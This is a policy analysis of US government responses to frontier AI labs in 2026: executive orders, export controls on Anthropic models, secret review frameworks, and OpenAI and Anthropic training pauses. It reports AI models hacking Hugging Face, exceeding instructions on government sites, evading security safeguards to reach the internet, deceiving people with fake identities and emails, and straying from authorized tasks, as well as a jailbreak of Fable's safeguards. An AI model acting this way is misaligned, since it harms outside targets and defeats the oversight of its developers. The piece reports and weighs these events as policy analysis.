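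Racing to build advanced AI has security risks too. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief who chaired a national commission on AI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. They argued that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence could provoke China into sabotaging American data centers before the project succeeded. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July petition, warned that fear of falling behind could make governments tolerate catastrophic risks.

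Competition with China is a strong reason against a long slowdown by American labs alone, and Amodei, Lifland and Trump largely agree on this. It is a weak reason against a short delay at one lab, which would barely change America's lead. It is also a weak reason for a lab to continue if it has lost confidence that it can control its own model, because Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins is true only if the winner can control what it has built.

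### Opposing a moratorium and opposing one firm's choice

Officials who oppose a moratorium object to a rule that would bind every lab, including labs that want to continue. An official who opposed a single firm's decision to pause would have to claim that the government knows better than the firm when its model is ready. Sacks explicitly declined to claim this. Johnson wanted companies to lead on safety, and Trump made self-policing his policy. The Pentagon's remarks are harder to classify, but they concern the country's position in a race.

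In September 2026, most of the people who talked about government compulsion wanted to use it to slow AI down. Amodei asked governments to make other frontier companies accept outside evaluators. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for an immediate law requiring new reviews and a role for human judgment in autonomous systems' decisions. Johnson was resisting this sort of compulsion when he warned against an emergency session.

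In February, Trump threatened to use the full power of the presidency against Anthropic. This is the closest any official has come to saying that a company must keep working, though the threat concerned an existing product. Nobody repeated it when Amodei proposed slowing the development of new models, although he and Trump had been in a bitter dispute for most of the year.

Trump and the Pentagon had an obvious opportunity to warn the labs, so their silence is some evidence of their attitude to a slowdown. But they were responding only to a proposal. No lab had yet announced a long delay or withdrawn a tool an agency needed, and Amodei had promised that training would continue. Officials had little reason to threaten anyone over a loss that might never happen.

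## When the government itself restrained frontier models

Months before Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, his administration had begun restraining frontier models. In June it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days and asked OpenAI to limit a model's release. In August it arranged with the leading labs to review new models before release. These actions count against the view that security officials only want speed. How much the actions would help a lab that paused over misalignment depends on what the officials feared.

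### How Mythos changed official thinking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications by itself. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the company had shared the model with 50 organizations, which were using it to find and patch weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic voluntarily held back a wider release.

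*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about Mythos. The New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer says the administration turned away from its hands-off policy largely because of alarm at what the model could do.

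By early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models, and it had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans. Some officials wanted the government to get each model first but not to block its release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). That preference is natural for people who defend networks, because if they get a model that is very good at finding flaws a few weeks before everyone else, they can patch the worst flaws and may not need to stop the release.

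### The draft Trump would not sign

The White House scheduled a signing ceremony for May 21 and invited the heads of the main AI companies. Trump called it off hours beforehand. The Times later described the draft as requiring labs to submit their models, but the full text, which appeared in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, made the review voluntary. A lab could have given the government access for up to 90 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners". The draft also explicitly ruled out any mandatory license.

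David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, led the opposition. He told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the final hours, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One person familiar with the discussions said Trump "just hates regulation". Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China and that the order "could have been a blocker", according to The Washington Times (2026).

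The industry was divided over the draft. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favored the voluntary reviews, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, joined more than 60 other conservative leaders in urging the president to sign it. Some objections were practical. One industry source asked why the Treasury Department should lead the search for software flaws, and whether sharing a model with the federal government for 90 days would stop a lab from letting allied governments test it.

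Ninety days is about half of the six-month lead that officials believe the United States has over China, so Trump's worry was understandable. But a review before release would not have stopped a lab from training its next model during the review, and the national lead depends on that training as well as on what companies are selling. Trump was also objecting to a delay that the government would have helped to cause, so his remarks are weak evidence of how he would treat a delay that a lab chose itself.

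### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on June 2 without a ceremony. It was very close to the draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identified two notable changes: the review period fell from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the officials to consult. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR executive and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the order a minor win for the industry but thought Sacks had lost the larger fight, because Trump signed practically the same document.

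#### How the review works

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up the system. They had to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

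A lab can then take three optional steps. It can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe the review as lasting up to a month before public release. If a lab planned to give its partners a model on October 1 and the public on November 1, the government could have it from September 1, two months before the public. The order gives officials no way to extend this early access and includes no instructions for what should happen if the tests go badly.

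The draft's clause against mandatory licensing stayed in the final text. Under it, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The White House said publicly that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". But the clause limits only what that section authorizes. Trump left agencies' powers under other laws intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

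#### Who gets a dangerous model first

Much of the order is about getting AI to defenders quickly. Trump told the cybersecurity agency to help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and officials could find software flaws and coordinate patches. The system delays wide access to a dangerous model so that the government and selected defenders can use it first. An official could support this and still want the lab to finish its next model as soon as possible.

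The order also requires narrower tests than those Biden sought under NSM-25, which included biological and chemical weapons and a model's ability to act without human direction. Trump named only cyber capabilities and put an intelligence agency in charge of judging them. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that labs might not know in advance whether a model meets the secret threshold. It also predicted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that voluntary reviews could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute feared that the government could "weaponize" the NSA director's discretion against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

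Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need for something it had dismantled in its first year.

### Anthropic's models go offline

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mythos was available only to selected organizations, but Fable was a commercial product with hundreds of millions of users and built-in safeguards against cyber misuse.

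Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not check users' nationalities that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, which went further than the government's letter required.

#### The jailbreak

The cause was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards to find software flaws and write demonstration code that exploited them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

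In June, a senior administration official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). This charge of carelessness contrasts with the Pentagon's complaint in February, during the dispute over military use, when it attacked the company for keeping restrictions on its models. In both cases, officials wanted the final decision about a model's risks.

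Anthropic objected that the same standard, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

#### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get an export license without public rulemaking. He relied on two provisions. One, in a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), nobody had used these grounds before to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country.

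Lawyers disagree mainly about whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A customer who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it.

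The government could reply that access lets a foreign lab distill the model by training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. Lawfare considered the legal framework "at least facially plausible", unlike the supply-chain designation. The case for the letter is probably strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights directly and weakest for ordinary customers. One customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

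#### How the restriction ended

On June 26, two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The government approved the model for a set of US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed offline until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew all the controls.

The Times reported that the government lifted the ban without a public explanation, but the June 30 letter listed three commitments from Anthropic. The company would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new safeguard that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's testing center agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick reserved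 the right to bring back the license requirement if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

In this case the government made a company keep a popular model offline until the company improved the model's safeguards, despite a real commercial cost and what officials call a race with China. However, export controls cannot make a paused lab resume.

#### A hold at the government's request

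The government restricted another model's release just by asking. On June 26, a lab that Mayer Brown does not name, evidently OpenAI, announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a "small group of trusted partners". The lab described this as a short-term step. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was released to the public on July 9, 13 days later.

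Spencer Fane doubts that such requests are entirely voluntary, because every lab had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Even so, the administration asked an American lab in June to wait, and the lab did. Officials would then have found it awkward to condemn another lab for holding back a model over a similar danger in July.

### The August review

The White House said it finished the review system by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials presented it to executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. Officials do not plan to publish it, so the details come from people they briefed.

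#### What the reviewers look for

Officials told the executives that the government would check that new models could not be used to make biological weapons or to break into classified American systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The June order covered only cyber capabilities. A model qualifies for review if it is closed (its maker does not release the weights), has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" has a clear definition, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

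A lab can hand over such a model for up to 30 days before release, and a group of officials from several agencies reviews it. Officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. At that stage, the lab has finished the expensive training and may already be working on a successor.

During those 30 days the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the lab's own employees would have limited use of it. The reported limit on employees' use could affect the pace of AI more than anything else in the system, because labs increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones. If a lab's researchers cannot freely use a model for a month, their work on its successor may slow a little. But officials seem to want the limit to protect against theft or leaks, and nobody has described it as a way to slow research.

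#### Why open models are exempt

The system does not cover open models, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. It expressly does not restrict them after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told the executives they were considering extending the system to open models.

One defense of the exemption is that a voluntary American review would never have reached the open models that worry Washington most, which come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot. One lobbyist told Axios that the review was "never going to be the right tool" for them. This defense holds for Chinese labs but not for American companies that release open models. An executive who had heard the policy told the Times that it made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous as closed ones. A company can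 switch off a closed model after a problem appears, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Open models therefore need testing before release more than closed models do.

#### Secret rules

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, called the secrecy "baffling" and said the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only the companies can read it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favors light regulation, objected to what he called a "de facto licensing regime".

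Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to move oversight to a civilian agency, did not want that oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus". Secrecy also weakens a cautious lab's position, because a lab that held back a model for being close to the government's threshold could not point to a public standard if customers or officials grew impatient.

### Talks with China

The strength of the China argument against a slowdown depends partly on whether officials are willing to discuss limits with Beijing. By August some Chinese officials were privately talking about forms of AI arms control. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the Times that China would not engage on nuclear weapons or missile defense but seemed more interested in discussing AI. By mid-September, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's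 next meeting with President Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

After that summit the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China said AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military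 SI* (2026).

The incident channel could be useful if a model got out of control. If an American lab's AI agents broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face, a quick explanation could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But officials would use the channel after something had gone wrong, and neither government has announced any limit on what its labs may train. A coordinated slowdown would need a way for each country to check that the other was complying, and the announced steps do not include one.

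### Misalignment and the pace of training

| Measure in 2026 | Main danger | Could the lab refuse? | Longest delay | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyberattacks | Yes | 30 days before release to partners | None |
| Restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cyberattacks using a jailbreak | No | 18 days | Foreign staff lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days |
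| Request to OpenAI | Cyberattacks | Yes, formally | 13 days | None known |
| August review | Biological weapons and break-ins to sensitive networks | Yes | 30 days | Might limit staff's use of new models |
| Talks with China | AI incidents and military decisions | No duties for labs announced | None | None |

The officials behind the four measures aimed at labs mainly worried that the wrong person would use a powerful model. Their remedies were to decide who got access first, keep some users out and strengthen safeguards against misuse. Misalignment is a different problem, because a misaligned model can do harm even when its user is authorized and intends none.

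By August officials had plenty of evidence of that problem. OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed three similar break-ins by its own models. In July Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models had acted against real targets.

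The list of dangers that officials gave the companies in August did not include this kind of behavior. The Times reported that month that Trump had shown no recent concern about AI agents escaping their confines or breaking into outside networks by themselves. His June order did tell prosecutors to give priority to crimes committed with AI agents, but it targeted people who use agents to break the law. As a side effect, a lab whose agents went too far by accident might face legal trouble, which could make it more careful.

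The government's tests could still catch some dangerous misaligned models indirectly. A model must be good at breaking into computers to escape its developer's systems and spread, and the NSA measures roughly that ability. But testing what a model can do on request does not show how it will behave unprompted. For example, a model could pass every test for biological weapons and still hide its mistakes from the analyst using it.

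None of the measures limited how fast a lab could train. The order's clause against licensing covers the "development" of models as well as their release, so Trump explicitly declined to claim power over training under the order. Under the June letter, Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days. This may have slowed some research, but the company could still train a new model.

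The delays were also short. Trump refused to sign a draft that allowed 90 days, then accepted 30, and the two holds in June each lasted less than three weeks. A lab that held a finished model for a month to fix a security flaw could reasonably say that it was following the government's example. That argument would be harder to make for a six-month training delay over misalignment, because the government had never asked a lab to wait that long or for that reason.

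## What the government did when companies slowed down in 2026

The government's restrictions on frontier models lasted weeks at most and did not limit training. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and delayed training, and OpenAI also shelved a finished model because of signs of misalignment. These decisions are the closest thing to a direct test of how officials respond to a voluntary safety pause.

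### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI first slowed down in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage after pretraining in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, so the slowdown lasted longer than two weeks. The company also stopped research in which models could run code or reach the internet, then restarted it piece by piece under stricter security.

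Those upgrades proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). In September, an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access, which led the company to delay training its most powerful models again (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI gave no date for resuming and said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press, September 26). The company also expected to have to "hit pause" again.

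Some federal agencies had a direct interest in the pause because OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while using government websites over the summer. A spokesperson for the Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information, and the Education Department said it had found no sign of any effect on its website. Neither agency commented on the pause in the statements Condon quotes.

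At about the same time, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He was talking about the country's progress, and in the remarks Condon quotes he did not mention OpenAI's decision or ask anyone to resume.

He had a good opportunity to object on September 29, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other executives came to the White House for the signing of the accord on self-policing. Instead, the companies agreed to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI had stopped training in order to deal with that problem. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them at the event, according to Robles (2026),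 in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Basu treats the accord as Washington's response to the year's AI safety failures. Neither his account nor the Reuters report mentions an order to resume training, a penalty or a change to any OpenAI contract. The accord was closer to support for OpenAI's pause than to pressure against it, although Trump did not present it as an endorsement.

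### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

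OpenAI's decision to withhold a finished model is the 2026 pause most relevant to how agencies would treat a lab that found misalignment. The company withheld the model because of how it behaved, not because criminals might misuse it. Accounts of the White House meeting the next day do not mention the model. Officials may have known about it before the public did, through the voluntary review system.

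The shelving had little effect on the Pentagon. Its 30-day deadline for fielding new models starts at public release, and GPT-6.1 Astra was never released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *AI #195* (2026) that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's customers therefore waited at most two months beyond the original date for a newer model. A year-long hold with no replacement would have tested officials' patience much more.

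### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. The models Anthropic already sold stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

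Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the programs that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. More than 100 technical staff were moving from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. The company also adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might grow longer.

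He described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He had some reason to say so, because the nonprofit METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of progress in late 2026 would be equivalent to losing about 12 weeks in late 2025.

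ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes no reply from the White House, the Pentagon or any other agency, and neither does Lotz. Neither report mentions an order, an inquiry or any action on contracts. Reporters might not have learned of a private call to Anthropic within hours, so these accounts are better evidence that officials did not object publicly than that they did not object at all.

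Investors did not object either. Anthropic had gone public on November 19. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

### What six weeks costs the country

Officials believe the United States has a six-month lead over China, or about 26 weeks, according to the Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. If every American lab stopped making progress for six weeks while Chinese labs kept their pace, the lead would shrink to about 20 weeks, a loss of about 23%.

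A six-week stop would use up 12% of a 12-month lead over China, but 46% of a three-month lead. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. American experts cited by the Times thought China might be less than six months behind.

The AI Futures Project got a far smaller number for what Anthropic actually did. Lifland reports that in the group's model of AI progress, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or between 1% and 2% of a six-month lead. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

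The gap between 42 days and two or three days arises because Anthropic put off only one step and continued its other research. The 23% figure assumes that all progress stops at every American lab. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods with existing models, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. This makes up most of the lost time before it affects what AI can do.

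By the same modeling, the 14-day wait matters more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up, because the wait applies again after each new model that advances the frontier, while the delay postpones a single pretraining run. As AI does more of the research, each wait also holds back work on the next model. Lifland estimates that keeping up the 14-day wait for as long as AI is speeding up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

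Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence, at 37 days. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

| What slows down | Delay | Share of a six-month lead |
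|---|---|---|
| All progress at all American labs, for six weeks | 42 days | 23% |
| One pretraining run, for six weeks (Lifland) | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | 1% to 2% |
| Use of each new model for research, for 14 days (Lifland) | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated | 8% |
| Same 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days until superintelligence | 20% |

The last column assumes that Chinese labs are not delayed themselves. The AI Futures Project disputes this, because Chinese labs would have less to copy or steal. The shares for the 14-day wait also assume that every leading American lab adopts it, and so far only Anthropic has said it will.

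An official estimating how much time the country lost to Anthropic's delay should use a figure much closer to three days than to six weeks. Even if the forecasters' model is off by a factor of five, the country would have lost about two weeks, which an American rival could make up. The 23% figure is useful for judging a nationwide halt to all frontier research, which neither company has proposed.

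The small number also weakens the case for the delay as a way to buy time before dangerous capabilities arrive. In September Amodei wrote that even with pacing, "Progress will still seem fast". But the forecast does not measure the delay's second purpose, which is to allow six more weeks of work on security and alignment. That work could make the next model safer even if it arrives almost as soon.

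### Why these pauses were easy to tolerate

None of these decisions took away a model that an agency was using. OpenAI unveiled new products on September 29, days after it stopped training, so its customers were gaining services during the pause. The former official who spoke of "unilateral disarmament" over Mythos, by contrast, was worried about losing a tool the government already had.

Rivals also kept developing AI. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models' abilities to AI helping to improve itself. An agency that wanted newer models could get them from Google. Nobody knows how officials would have reacted if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all stopped at once.

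The Pentagon's silence about Anthropic is especially hard to interpret. The department had already canceled its agreement with the company and banned its products, so it had little business left to withhold. In May a Times reporter asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the department's favor. "Not at the Department of War," he answered. An official who feels that way might be pleased to see the company fall behind. The NSA had more to lose because it was still using Mythos, but the delay did not affect the versions it had.

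OpenAI is a better test in this respect, because the Pentagon could have threatened either its large prototype award or its agreement to supply classified networks. But OpenAI was also on good terms with the president. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times.

Public opinion may have protected both companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. With midterm elections on November 3, the White House had little to gain from ordering a company to resume work that the company had called unsafe.

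As of December 5, Anthropic's announcement was five days old. The Pentagon's dispute with the company took months to go from private negotiation to a public ultimatum, so a few quiet days are weak evidence of how officials will behave in January, particularly if Amodei extends the delay. Officials have had longer to respond to OpenAI's September pause, so it is stronger evidence of toleration.

### Amodei's request for a power to halt development

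In the essay that disclosed the delay, Amodei also asked for a law that would let the government block a company from releasing a model, or from training or using one internally, if the model presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". He wanted these decisions to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid what he called "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had made a similar request in June, after the Commerce Department's letter about Fable and Mythos.

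Amodei proposed five elements for the law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models.
- Independent evaluators inside each company would have roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
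- The government would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Under such a law, officials would learn of a lab's plans before each large training run, as they did under Biden's reporting rule, and could also stop the run. The law would not give them power to make a lab start or resume one. A lab might still find its own pauses harder to defend, because an agency that had reviewed a run and let it proceed could ask why the lab was waiting.

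Amodei's proposal addresses David Sacks's objection to letting a government approval process replace product liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability, and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. Amodei also argued that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and he supported three bills on chips and export controls.

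Lifland supports the blocking power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. He would also prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, since a rule based on capability thresholds requires someone to decide when a model is safe enough. The need for such judgments is a serious difficulty for Amodei's plan, because OpenAI could not fully contain its own models after a summer of security work, and an outside agency would usually know less about them.

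Neither Lotz nor the Associated Press reports an official answer to the request. The administration's existing policies suggest it is unlikely to agree. Trump's June order expressly disclaimed any mandatory license, and in May he had refused to sign a draft that provided for reviews of up to 90 days. The September accord refers to possible future "laws or regulations", which leaves him some room to change his mind. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). They could pass a bill along these lines, but Trump could veto it.
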